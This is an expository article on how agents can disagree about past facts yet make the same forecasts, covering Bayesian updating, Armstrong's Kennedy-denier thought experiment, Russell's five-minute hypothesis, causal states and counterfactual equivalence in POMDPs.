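# Decoupling beliefs about the past from predictions of future observations

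## How a belief about the past enters a prediction

In probability and decision theory, decoupling occurs when two agents disagree about a past fact but assign the same, or nearly the same, probabilities to whatever they may observe from now on. An agent is anything, such as a person or a computer program, that holds beliefs of varying strength and revises them on evidence. Disagreement about the past usually affects forecasts. Someone who thinks a plumber repaired the boiler last week is more confident of having hot water than someone who thinks the plumber never came. Some disagreements have no such effect, and a few can last forever without either side forecasting worse than the other. Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *JFK was not assassinated* illustrates decoupling with an agent that can never believe Kennedy was assassinated but comes to expect nearly the same news as everybody else. The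 mathematics that explains how this can happen is short and predates the post.

### From evidence to forecast

A history is a complete account of what happened up to a given time, including facts nobody observed. An observation is whatever reaches the agent, such as an instrument reading or a playing card. Before an observation arrives, the agent gives each history a probability, the prior. Each history makes the observation more or less probable, and statisticians call that probability the likelihood. The agent's revised probability for the history, once the observation is in, is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the three:

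P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

Here h is a history, o is the observation, and "|" means "given". P(o) is the sum of P(o | h) × P(h) over all histories, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the same operation into two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The article's example is the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Einstein's theory entailed that the Sun deflects light, and Eddington's expeditions observed the deflection, so the possibilities without deflection fell to zero and the theory's probability rose. These steps work when each possibility is detailed enough to settle whether the observation occurs. If a history leaves the observation to chance, the agent instead multiplies the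 history's probability by the likelihood before rescaling. Rescaling by a common factor matters for disputes about the past because it preserves the ratios between probabilities. If two histories fit the evidence equally well, an agent who began twice as confident in one of them stays twice as confident in it.

To forecast, the agent averages over histories. The result is the predictive distribution:

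P(x | data) = Σ P(x | h, data) × P(h | data), summed over all histories h

The probability an agent assigns to the next observation x is a weighted average of the probabilities of x under each possible history, where the weights are the agent's posterior probabilities for those histories. The agent's beliefs about what happened affect the prediction only through these weights. Two agents can have very different weights and still make the same prediction, because different weights can produce the same average.

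### When the disputed fact drops out

Suppose that somebody tossed a coin yesterday and put a cup over it before anyone could look. This morning a dealer shuffles an ordinary pack of 52 cards, paying no attention to the coin, and prepares to turn over the top card. Ana gives heads a probability of 0.9. Ben, for reasons of his own, gives heads zero. Half the pack is red whichever way the coin fell, so their probabilities for a red card are:

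Ana: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 1/2

Ben: 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is exact decoupling. A red card is as likely after heads as after tails, so each agent's weights multiply equal numbers, and because the weights sum to 1, they don't affect the forecast. The equal likelihood also means that the cards are not evidence about the coin. Ana's odds stay at nine to one however many cards she sees, so turning over more will not settle the argument.

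Now let the dealer peek under the cup before he shuffles. If he sees heads he removes half the black cards, which leaves a pack two-thirds red. If he sees tails he removes half the red ones, which leaves a pack one-third red. The forecasts part at once:

Ana: 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633

Ben: 0 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 0.333

The gap of 0.3 between the forecasts is the difference between the two probabilities for heads (0.9) multiplied by the difference between the two packs (1/3). With only two possible histories, the forecasts agree exactly when at least one of these differences is zero.

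If Ana and Ben could count the cards in the altered pack, the coin would drop out again. The composition of the pack is what the theory of random processes calls the state: everything one needs to know of the past in order to compute the future. Writing s for the present state, the predictive formula becomes

P(x | data) = Σ P(x | s) × P(s | data), summed over all present states s

A prediction of future observations depends on beliefs about the present state and about how states produce observations. Two agents who share these beliefs make the same predictions, even if they disagree about the past.

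*How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, a post on memory and prediction, describes a narrator who is travelling to a meeting and remembers copying a presentation to a laptop. The narrator's partner has no such memory. If an infallible informant told them both that the narrator had copied the file, her forecast for the meeting would improve a great deal and the narrator's only slightly. She then opens the laptop and finds the file there. After that, it makes no difference to the meeting whether the narrator or someone else copied it. If the file is gone when they reach the office, its absence will not be evidence that the narrator forgot to copy it.

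The post adds that exact decoupling is limited in practice because agents inside the world see very little of its state. Most of the state is hidden from them, behind walls or inside skulls, so for them the past and the future remain statistically dependent, and learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other. A commenter on the post raised the related question of what a state has to include. In classical mechanics, computing the future requires the velocities of all the particles as well as their positions. Anyone who says that a past fact no longer matters is therefore claiming that a description of the present is complete, and one overlooked trace of the fact can be enough to make that claim false.

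### A prior of zero, and how other explanations make up for it

Ben's zero did no harm when the dealer ignored the coin, but it does when the dealer peeks. Suppose the coin landed heads, so the pack is two-thirds red, and the dealer returns each card and reshuffles before turning over the next. A red card is twice as probable from this pack as from the other, and a black card half as probable, so each red card doubles the odds on heads and each black card halves them. A sceptic who started by giving heads one chance in a million would reach even odds once the red cards outnumbered the black by twenty, since 2^20 is a little over a million.

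Ben's probability stays at zero however many cards he sees, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and then divides by a positive number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same exception in its eclipse example, where surprising evidence significantly raises confidence in a hypothesis "unless it is zero to begin with". As long as Ben considers only the two histories, he will go on expecting one red card in three while two in three turn up, and anyone who bets against him at those odds can expect to win. Bayesians disagree about whether his prior is irrational. Some hold that coherence requires a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for any claim that is neither logically true nor logically false. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, so those who do not count this stricter rule as part of coherence would allow Ben's.

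His forecasts recover if he has another story to fall back on. Let him allow one chance in a thousand that the coin landed tails and the dealer misread it as heads. Ana trusts the dealer's eyesight. Suppose that the cards arrive in the expected proportion, two red for each black:

| Cards seen | Ana: coin was heads | Ben: coin was heads | Ben: tails, but misread | Ana: next card red | Ben: next card red | Gap |
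|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.633 | 0.334 | 0.300 |
| 20 red, 10 black | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.667 | 0.502 | 0.165 |
| 40 red, 20 black | over 0.9999 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.0003 |

After sixty cards, Ben is as sure as ever that the coin fell tails, but his forecasts are almost exactly the same as Ana's. This is approximate decoupling. Ben explains the cards by the misreading instead of the history he excludes, so he agrees with Ana about the pack while still disagreeing about the toss. The agent in the Kennedy example returns to ordinary forecasts in the same way.

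The lower the probability Ben initially gives the misreading, the more cards he needs to see before he considers it likely. A surplus of ten red cards raised it from one in a thousand to about even odds. If he had started at one in a million, he would have needed a surplus of twenty, and if he had started at zero, no number of cards would have raised it.

Ana and Ben also agree only about observations that the substitute history predicts in the same way as the excluded one. If they ask the dealer what he saw, both now expect him to answer "heads". If somebody lifts the cup and the coin lies heads up, Ana is not surprised, but every history Ben considers gives that observation a probability of zero. Bayes' rule divides by P(o), so it applies only to evidence that is true in at least some of the possibilities under consideration. To update on what he sees, Ben must already have given a little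 probability to some other history, such as one in which somebody turned the coin over during the night.

### How far apart two forecasts are, and whether the start matters

The last column of the table gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

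The distance depends on how much of the future the distributions cover. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.01 for a single toss. For 100,000 tosses it is above 0.99, because the event "more than 50,500 heads" has a probability below 0.001 with the fair coin and above 0.999 with the other. Two agents can thus agree closely about the next observation and almost totally disagree about the long run, so a claim that their forecasts have converged means little unless it specifies the horizon. After sixty cards, Ana's and Ben's forecasts are close even for the entire future sequence. The distance between them is about 0.001, which is the probability Ben still gives to the pack being one-third red.

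In the card game, evidence brought the forecasts together. Forecasts can also converge without evidence if the effect of the process's starting point fades over time. Mathematicians call a process ergodic if it cannot be trapped in one part of its possible states, so that its long-run frequencies do not depend on its starting point. Imagine a town where a sunny day follows a sunny day with probability 0.8 and follows a rainy day with probability 0.4. In the long run, two days in three are sunny, whatever the weather was on day one. Suppose two people cannot see the weather, and one is certain that day one was sunny while the other is certain that it rained. Each day multiplies the gap between their forecasts by 0.4, the difference between 0.8 and 0.4. After ten days the gap is about 0.0001, although neither has seen any evidence or changed their belief about day one.

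The dealer's game with the altered pack is not ergodic. Yesterday's toss determined the mix of cards in the pack, so the frequency of red cards will be two-thirds or one-third for as long as he deals. Even in an ergodic process, a disagreement about the starting state can still affect predictions. If sunny and rainy days strictly alternated, half of all days would be sunny whichever came first, but the first day's weather would still determine today's.

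### A world five minutes old

The philosopher Bertrand Russell described the extreme case of a different past that leaves expectations unchanged. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he considered the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete in every detail, with inhabitants who remembered things that never happened. He argued that this is logically possible because everything that makes up a memory-belief is happening now, and no logically necessary connection holds between events at different times. Nothing that happens now or later can therefore disprove the hypothesis.

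Russell denied that he was proposing the non-existence of the past as a serious hypothesis, and he called it, like all sceptical hypotheses, "logically tenable, but uninteresting". He used it to analyse what occurs when people remember, and in the same lecture he counted the fact that we have knowledge of the past among the data that any theory of memory must respect. He returned to the idea in 1935, in a chapter on evolution that the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan reproduces. There he was responding to the naturalist Gosse, who had tried to reconcile Genesis with geology by proposing that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. Russell replied that if such things are possible, there is no reason to put the creation at one date rather than another, and we might all have begun five minutes ago with holes in our socks. He wrote that this is logically possible but that "nobody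 can believe it".

Russell's claim is also weaker than decoupling. Even if no observation can disprove a hypothesis, it and its rival may assign different probabilities to the same observation. Their predictions match only if we also assume that the newly created world follows the same laws the old one would have followed. The formula for states then applies, because both histories lead to the same present and the present fixes the probabilities of what follows. In that case, no evidence will ever shift the odds between the two histories. But the assumption is questionable, because people learned those laws from records that, on the five-minute hypothesis, describe events that never happened. Physicists meet a similar difficulty when they reason backwards from the present using laws that work equally well in both directions of time.

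Norman Malcolm argued that the five-minute hypothesis does not express a logical possibility, and James W. Cornman answered that it does. *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) examined both arguments and concluded that apparent memories of certain events, together with records of them, are logically incompatible with the events' not having occurred. Without some restriction, this conclusion seems too strong, because it would rule out a forger who plants both the documents and the memories. If it is right, the five-minute world should be given a probability of zero on logical grounds, but the example of Ana and Ben's coin is unaffected.

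Baldwin (2001), in *Russell on Memory*, points out that Russell had once held a view that answers the sceptic. In 1912 Russell took memory to be direct acquaintance with past things, fallible but good enough as a reason to reject the five-minute hypothesis. He had given up that view by 1921, but Baldwin finds materials for another reply in Russell's book of that year, which he reads as an early theory of mental states in terms of their causes and functions. Both replies bear on whether we know that the past was real, but neither gives someone who believes the world is old a reason to expect anything different tomorrow from someone who believes it is new.

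Russell noted in 1921 that some of what he remembered was trivial and had no visible importance for the future. He held that such a memory is still true or false because of the past event, whatever follows from believing it. On that view, the two believers still have something to disagree about, and Ben is wrong about the coin even if he never again loses a bet on the cards.

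## A thought experiment about an agent that cannot believe Kennedy was shot

Ben's zero probability concerned a coin that nobody else had looked at. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong uses an event with films, witnesses and a body, the killing of President John F. Kennedy in Dallas in November 1963. His agent, called the denier here, assigns a probability of exactly zero to the claim that anyone ever assassinated Kennedy. It is otherwise an ordinary Bayesian, and it keeps receiving evidence for as long as it looks.

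### From Dallas to the miracle

Suppose first that the shooting has not happened yet and the denier runs the president's security. It sends the Secret Service agents home because it believes there will be no shooting to prevent. Since the shooting is still in the future, the denier's belief about it is a prediction, and acting on that prediction leaves the president unprotected when he is shot.

Immediately after the shooting, the denier rejects everything it sees and hears about it. It believes that the films are faked or misread, the witnesses are deluded, and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. Even people who reject the official story almost all agree that somebody killed the president, so the denier concludes that the plotters invented these rival theories as a distraction. Its forecasts are poor at this stage because it expects a participant to confess or a document exposing the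 hoax to turn up.

No confession comes, and none of the leads the denier follows turns up evidence of a hoax, so it gradually stops expecting the hoax to collapse. People who have faked the evidence this well will presumably keep doing so, so the denier begins to expect that the next piece of evidence will support the assassination. Its forecasts are now close to everyone else's, although it still doesn't believe Kennedy was shot.

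If the agent investigates very thoroughly, it may give up the conspiracy as well. A perfect and undetectable plot is improbable, and at some point a miracle becomes the more probable explanation, in which Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and the president's head exploded at the same instant from unrelated natural causes. Having accepted one miracle, the agent has reason to look for others, but it finds none and settles on a single, unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace. Armstrong concludes that the agent then assigns almost the same probabilities to future events as one that accepts the standard account.

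### Two pasts with one future

The miracle lets the denier keep its belief about the past and still make the same predictions as everyone else. In one history Oswald's bullet killed Kennedy, and in the other he missed and Kennedy's head exploded anyway. The two histories differ up to a moment in Dallas, and from then on they contain the same body, films and witnesses. This is a merging event, meaning one after which two different histories lead to the same future. Armstrong calls it a "scrambling point", and describes the common future as one in which "everything appears as if JFK was assassinated". In the formula for states, both histories lead to the same present, so choosing between them doesn't change the forecast.

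The denier only has to believe that the merging event happened, even if it never did. But the event has to be undetectable. If a head that explodes from natural causes showed different injuries from one hit by a bullet, the pathologist's report would differ between the two histories, and they would not merge until every such trace was gone.

A conspiracy merges the two histories less completely, because conspirators can be found. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a review of how people protect their beliefs from contrary evidence, describes a parallel case from astronomy. Le Verrier helped to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by postulating an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. He also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and general relativity later accounted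 for the orbit without it. Vulcan fitted Mercury's orbit, but anyone who believed in it also expected to see a planet through a telescope. Believing in plotters gives the denier false expectations of the same kind, whereas believing in its final miracle gives it almost none.

Armstrong says the denier will eventually reach the merging event as long as the world is complex and random enough. He presents this as plausible but does not prove it. The convergence theorems discussed later give an exact condition. The same post considers the reverse arrangement, in which a belief changes the future but not the past, as part of a design for an Oracle, a hypothetical AI system that only answers questions.

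### Putting numbers on the stages

*JFK was not assassinated* contains no calculation, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the denier considers three explanations of the evidence. A clumsy conspiracy has a prior of 0.1 and fakes each new item successfully with probability 0.5. A thorough conspiracy has a prior of 0.001 and succeeds with probability 0.99. The miracle has a prior of one in a trillion, and under it every item supports the assassination with probability 1, just as under the standard account. The rest of the denier's prior was on histories in which nobody reports a shooting, and the first news bulletins ruled those out.

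After n items, all of them supporting the assassination, the weights of the three explanations are:

Clumsy conspiracy: 0.1 × 0.5^n

Thorough conspiracy: 0.001 × 0.99^n

Miracle: 10^-12

The table rescales these weights to add up to 1 and averages the success rates, as in the card game.

| Items seen | Clumsy conspiracy | Thorough conspiracy | Miracle | Next item supports the assassination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
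| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | about 10^-11 | 0.505 |
| 7 | 0.456 | 0.544 | under 10^-9 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.903 | about 10^-9 | 0.942 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about 10^-9 | 0.990 |
| 2,062 | negligible | 0.4999 | 0.5001 | 0.995 |
| 2,500 | negligible | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |

The thorough conspiracy starts out a hundred times less probable than the clumsy one, but each item multiplies its relative probability by 1.98, so it becomes the more probable of the two at the seventh item. The miracle starts out a billion times less probable than the thorough conspiracy, and each item raises its relative probability by only about 1 per cent, so it takes 2,062 items to become more probable.

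Most of the improvement in the forecast comes early. Someone who accepts the standard account expects the next item to support it with probability 1. After twenty items the denier's probability is within 0.01 of that, though it still firmly believes in a conspiracy. The miracle matters for longer forecasts. A plot that succeeds 99 times in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of faking the next hundred items without a slip, so after twenty items the denier thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the next hundred will expose the plot. After 2,500 items it puts that chance below 1 per cent.

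As with Ben's misreading, a lower prior means a longer wait, and each further factor of ten against the miracle adds about 229 items. If the denier also gave the miracle zero probability, its forecast would stay at 0.99 forever. The real record is messier than this example because it includes mistaken witnesses and stray documents. A realistic miracle hypothesis would have to predict those at the same rate as the standard account does, since the first one would rule out any hypothesis that gave them zero probability.

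Each year without a leak is also evidence against a conspiracy. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled the chance that a secret gets out when a single leak is enough to expose it. His lowest estimate, from the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, is about four leaks per million conspirators per year. With a constant 5,000 conspirators, his formula gives a 64 per cent chance of exposure within fifty years, so fifty years of silence would cut the weight of such a plot to a little over a third. To make the miracle as probable as the plot, silence alone would have to cut that weight by a factor of a billion, which would take more than a thousand years at the same rate. Grimes took his estimates from secrets that did get out, which tends to exaggerate the risk, although he partly offset this by counting whole staffs as conspirators.

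### Where the blame goes

E. T. Jaynes worked through a similar calculation in his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), in a section called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In a published experiment, a woman guessed cards with a one in five chance of being right each time. She reportedly made 9,410 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, where chance would give about 7,420. If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations, the data would make telepathy practically certain. Jaynes then adds a group of explanations he calls deception, ranging from careless record-keeping and a hidden mirror to outright fraud. These predict the scores as well as telepathy does, and he considers each of them more probable to begin with, so more impressive scores make him more confident that deception occurred.

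The denier reasons the same way when it infers a hoax from the films. No experiment could persuade the denier, but Jaynes gave telepathy a prior of about one in ten billion, so an experiment that made deception less probable than that could have persuaded him.

A formula that Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens shows the difference a zero makes. Let h be a central belief, a an auxiliary assumption that connects it to observation, and d an observation that refutes the two together but tells the agent nothing else. Then

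P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

For the denier, h is "nobody killed Kennedy" and a might be "the films are genuine". A less extreme sceptic might assign a probability of 0.9 to h and, given h, 0.5 to a. Seeing the films lowers this sceptic's probability for h to 0.82. The denier assigns h a probability of 1, which makes the numerator and denominator equal, so h stays at 1 and only the probability of the auxiliary assumption a falls.

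Gershman adds that the surviving auxiliary hypotheses may look like excuses, but they survived because they fit the data. This is why the denier's forecasts recover, as Ben's did.

The surviving explanations may still not be sensible. In *counterfactual control incentives*, a later post with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong cites the Kennedy example as a case where reasoning from a very unlikely world turns out "surprisingly sensible", but warns that it can also turn out completely crazy. One of the post's examples is an algorithm that matches players in a mobile game. Its designers want to stop it from manipulating what players think of the weapons. They therefore make it plan as if seeing an opponent's flashy mace had taught a player to use maces without changing the player's opinion of them. The few real players like this might be unusual, such as an artist who ignores how powerful a weapon is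 and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then treat every player as if they were like the artist. The denier could go wrong similarly if the miracle with the highest prior also implied further miracles next week.

### Why moderate investigation is worst

A commenter on the post asked whether an agent could run into trouble by investigating too little, perhaps just before an important action. Armstrong replied that the error is largest after a moderate amount of investigation. Whether anybody killed Kennedy makes little practical difference to most people. A denier who investigates a little comes to believe in an extraordinarily efficient government conspiracy. One who investigates a lot comes to believe in miracles generally, and only a massive investigation narrows this to one specific miracle.

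The denier's forecast for the next item about Kennedy gets better at every step in the table, which seems to contradict him, but its forecasts about other things can get much worse. Suppose the government publishes a report on a chemical spill. The denier thinks that an organisation able to fake the Kennedy evidence would falsify this report with probability 0.2, and that otherwise the chance is 0.01. Before it looks into the assassination, it puts the chance that the report is false at 0.012. After twenty items, it is nearly certain that the efficient organisation exists, and the figure is 0.200. After 2,500 items, when it has mostly switched to the miracle, the figure is back to 0.012.

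Evidence about other events would limit how much the false belief distorts the agent's predictions. If the agent also checked a few hundred government reports and found no more falsification than usual, it would conclude that the plotters, however capable, limited their deception to the events in Dallas. Similarly, a belief in miracles tends to shrink to a belief in one miracle as other events turn out to have ordinary explanations. Armstrong therefore expects the false belief to be dangerous when the assassination is relevant to a prediction and the agent has few other relevant samples.

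For some predictions, the agent can find only a few samples, however hard it looks. Assassins have killed four American presidents, but an agent that denies Kennedy was shot counts three. If it estimates the danger to future presidents from American history alone, its rate is a quarter too low, and further evidence about Dallas will not correct it. If it uses attacks on heads of state around the world, one missing case hardly matters. After a merging event, two histories can imply the same present and still lead an agent to different estimates of how often something happens, because it learns such frequencies from the past.

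### When the question is about the past itself

The commenter jollybard objected that a prior of zero could have severe consequences, for example if a nearly omniscient questioner asked the denier whether Oswald murdered Kennedy and killed it for a wrong answer. After an exchange with another commenter, jollybard conceded that the person being interrogated should lie. Lying works if the questioner goes by the public record, because the denier can predict what the record contains. It doesn't work if the questioner knows what really happened, because the denier expects such a questioner to accept "no" and is killed for giving that answer.

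The objection is sound, and it limits the argument. A questioner with direct knowledge of the past can connect the disputed event to a future observation without going through the merging event, like lifting the cup off Ben's coin. As long as such a connection exists, the two histories have not fully merged. Jollybard also pointed out that anyone who wanted to exploit the denier's zero probability would first have to know about it, which is hard if the belief has so little effect on behaviour. A deliberate trap is therefore unlikely, though somebody could still ask the question by chance.

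The past can also matter to a decision without affecting any observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* describes two people who argue about a fallen tree although neither expects to see or hear anything the other doesn't. The essay does not dismiss every belief of this kind, because much of the world can't be observed directly. Suppose Oswald had lived to stand trial and the denier, by now convinced of the miracle, had been the judge. It would have predicted the testimony as well as any other judge, but it would have considered him guilty of attempted murder because it believed he missed. An agent that cares about what people did, as well as what it will observe, can act differently from others because of what it believes about the past, even when it makes the same predictions.

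### Doubting its own mind

Another commenter asked whether the denier would ever question its own sanity. Armstrong first answered that technically it would not, because an agent that maximises expected utility has no model of itself, though in practice it might behave as if it did question its sanity. When the commenter Lumifer asked what prevents such an agent from having a self-model, Armstrong withdrew the point. He said instead that the denier would not question its sanity because it can change its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, which has no effect on a prior of zero.

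The denier can still explain the evidence by doubting its own mind. Suppose it gives one chance in a million to a mental fault that makes everything about Kennedy look like evidence of an assassination. With the numbers used above, this explanation becomes more probable than the thorough conspiracy after 688 items, and the miracle is never the most probable explanation. The denier would then believe that it was deluded about Kennedy and expect the delusion to continue, which gives the right forecasts. It would not conclude that somebody had killed him, even if it knew that its designers had set that probability to zero. Believing in a broader fault, one that made all of its senses unreliable, would do much more harm to its other forecasts.

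### Bringing back a discarded hypothesis

Lumifer still objected that a well-designed reasoner should not get stuck like this. People sometimes retrace their reasoning and reconsider something they had ruled out, and this ability is especially useful to an agent that cannot be sure its list of hypotheses is complete. Armstrong agreed that an agent might be able to acquire new priors, but said this would be a different design.

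Lumifer's objection is surely right as a point about design, and history provides examples. Jaynes recalls in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed the idea of stones falling from the sky. A fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study, and Laplace was among those who changed their minds. Those who did so either had never really given meteorites a probability of zero or had some way of recovering from it. Armstrong's claim survives the objection because it concerns an agent that cannot recover, yet whose forecasts still become nearly normal.

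If the denier could reconsider discarded hypotheses, it would also need to know when to do so. A rule that reopened them whenever current forecasts were failing would work in the first days after the shooting, but it would never apply once the denier believed in the miracle, because its forecasts would then be excellent. The denier would do better to keep a running total of its surprise. In the numerical example, the probabilities it gave to the first 2,500 items multiply to about one in a hundred billion, whereas the standard account gives the same sequence a probability of 1. That gap remains however well the denier predicts afterwards.

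### The believer who expects the experiment to fail

One commenter, who later withdrew the comment, compared the denier to eminent scientists who never accepted a new theory. Armstrong thought the scientists' case was slightly different, because society reaches the right conclusion even though a few members remain wrong. He suggested a closer analogy with a believer in psychics who has plenty of excuses ready to explain away experiments, and who keeps the belief but now expects the next test to fail.

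Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* describes a similar person, who claims to have a dragon in the garage but can anticipate exactly which experimental results will need an excuse. Yudkowsky infers that the claimant must have an accurate model of the situation alongside the professed belief. The denier has only one model, in which the miracle makes the false past consistent with the accurate forecast.

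Excuses alone are not a sign of decoupling. *When Rituals Fail*, which applies Gershman's account to religious practice, describes a community that performs a rainmaking ritual, gets no rain, and blames somebody who broke a taboo. If its members expect rain from the next ritual just as confidently as before, the excuse has protected their belief without improving their forecasts. They resemble Armstrong's believer only if they have also come to expect that somebody will break a taboo next time.

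Real conspiracy believers may not change their beliefs as the denier does. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants who had rated incompatible claims, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death. They converted the ratings into probabilities and counted a participant as incoherent if the probabilities of two incompatible claims added up to more than 1. Among the strongest conspiracy believers, the probability of being incoherent was 91 per cent, though the exact figure is uncertain because agreement ratings measure probability only roughly. The denier's predictions improve because its explanations compete for a fixed total probability, so the clumsy conspiracy has to lose whatever the thorough one gains. Someone who can believe both at once does not have to give up the clumsy one,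 and may go on expecting the confession.

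## Proofs that different pasts can give the same predictions, and where the agreement stops

The denier's forecasts came very close to matching everyone else's, but an exact match is also possible. Proving when one occurs requires a test for which differences between pasts matter to the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, give such a test for processes that produce a sequence of symbols under rules that do not change over time.

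### Sorting pasts by the futures they lead to

Take every sequence that the process could have produced up to now. Put two of these pasts in the same group if they give every possible future, however long, the same probability. Shalizi and Crutchfield call each group a causal state. Anyone who knows the group can forecast as well as someone who knows the whole past, because all the members of a group share one distribution over futures:

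P(future | causal state, past) = P(future | causal state)

This is the earlier formula for states, plus a method for finding them. An agent can mistake one past for another in the same group without making its forecasts worse, but its forecasts suffer if it picks a past from the wrong group.

No coarser sorting would predict as well. Combining pasts from two groups blends two different forecast distributions, and the blend has more uncertainty than the two distributions have on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield use this to prove that any sorting that predicts as well as the causal states must be a subdivision of them, apart from pasts with a total probability of zero. A forecaster can therefore forget whatever distinguishes the pasts within a group, but has to remember which group the past belongs to.

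Their pasts consist of visible symbols, but the same sorting works for histories that include hidden facts, such as the coin under the cup, as long as the model gives each history a distribution over futures. Heads and tails belonged to one group when the dealer ignored the coin and to separate groups when he peeked. To make the same predictions, agents who are unsure of the history only need to agree on the total probability of each group, not on how to divide it among the members.

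### A smudged digit

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, describe two processes that print 0s and 1s. One of them, the Golden Mean Process, prints either digit with equal probability after a 1 and always prints a 1 after a 0. The probabilities for the next digit depend only on the last digit, so the process has two causal states.

Suppose the tape ends in 1 ? 1, where the middle digit is smudged. Ana is certain it was a 0 and Ben is certain it was a 1. The last digit is a 1 either way, so both give a 0 and a 1 equal chances of coming next. They also agree about every digit after that, so no later digit is evidence about the smudged one.

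If the smudged digit is the last one on the tape, Ana is certain the next digit will be a 1, while Ben gives a 1 a probability of one half. If the machine prints a 1 (a merging event), their predictions agree from then on, though they will always disagree about the smudged digit. If it prints a 0, Ana has seen an outcome she had given zero probability.

The Even Process prints 1s only in runs of even length, with 0s on either side. After an even number of 1s (including none), it prints either digit with equal probability, and after an odd number it always prints another 1. Suppose the tape ends in 0 ? 1 1 1, where ? is the smudge. Ana believes the smudge was a 0, so she counts three 1s in the current run and predicts another 1 with probability 1. Ben believes it was a 1, so he counts four and gives another 1 a probability of one half. If a 1 arrives, Ana counts four and Ben counts five, so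 their predictions swap. They swap again with each new 1, always differing by one half, until a 0 proves one of them wrong.

A smudged digit four places back doesn't affect predictions in the Golden Mean Process but is decisive in this Even Process example, so the age of a fact is a poor guide to whether it still matters. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that no fixed number of recent digits is enough to predict the Even Process, although it has only two causal states, one for odd runs and one for even.

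The two processes also differ in how much the future reveals about the past. Suppose an observer starts watching the Golden Mean Process now and never stops. If the first digit they see is a 0, the one before it was a 1. If the first digit is a 1, the one before it was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, and nothing they see later will change that. Barnett and Crutchfield measure this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. There are 0.918 bits of uncertainty about which of the two causal states the process is in, and seeing the entire future removes only about 0.252 bits. For the Even Process it removes all 0.918, because the first 0 shows whether the run of 1s was odd or even when the observer started watching.

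A process like the Golden Mean is called cryptic. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that someone who knows its causal state in one direction of time may still be unsure of its state in the other. An observer can therefore know enough to predict the future without knowing enough to reconstruct the past.

### What the other button would have shown

Nobody's actions affect the digits on those tapes. To include actions, machine learning researchers often use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each turn the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent cannot see which one. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, then chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action.

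Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, asks when two POMDPs are interchangeable. They are observationally equivalent if they give every sequence of observations the same probability, whatever rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent can then never tell which of the two it is in.

Consider a machine with a left button, a right button and a lamp. The agent may press one button once, then the lamp shows green or amber and the game ends. Ana believes that the machine tosses a fair coin to choose the color when somebody presses a button. Ben believes that somebody set the machine last night to show either green or amber, with equal probability, whichever button the agent presses. In Armstrong's example, which has the same structure, one model has a single start state and random outcomes, and the other has two hidden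 start states and fixed outcomes.

Ana's and Ben's models are observationally equivalent because both give green a probability of one half whichever button the agent presses, and there is nothing to observe afterwards.

Now suppose that the agent presses the left button and the lamp shows green. How probable is it that the right button would have given amber? Armstrong's formula goes back to the moment before the press. It uses the actual result to update the probability of each hidden state at that moment, then runs the model forward with the other action:

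P(right would have given amber | left gave green) = Σ P(s | left gave green) × P(amber | s, right), summed over all hidden states s

Ana's model has only one start state, and the green lamp tells her nothing about the toss that the other button would have caused. In Ben's model the green lamp shows that the setting was green:

Ana: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Ben: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

One agent cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns a press that never took place, but two agents could. Armstrong's 2018 definition uses several agents in one environment, where any two that are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action get the same result. Models are counterfactually equivalent if they assign the same joint probabilities to everything these agents would see. If one agent presses left and the other presses right, Ana assigns probability one quarter to green on the left and amber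 on the right, while Ben assigns it zero. Armstrong proves that counterfactual equivalence implies observational equivalence, but the machine example shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

### Tossing every coin in advance

It is tempting to put Ben's zero down to his belief that somebody fixed the result last night. The real reason is that, in his model, one setting controls both buttons. Suppose he believes instead that somebody tossed two fair coins last night, one for each button, and wrote down the results. There are now four possible settings, each with a probability of one quarter. A green lamp on the left rules out two of them. In one of the remaining two the right button gives green, and in the other it gives amber:

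Ben, with two coins: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5

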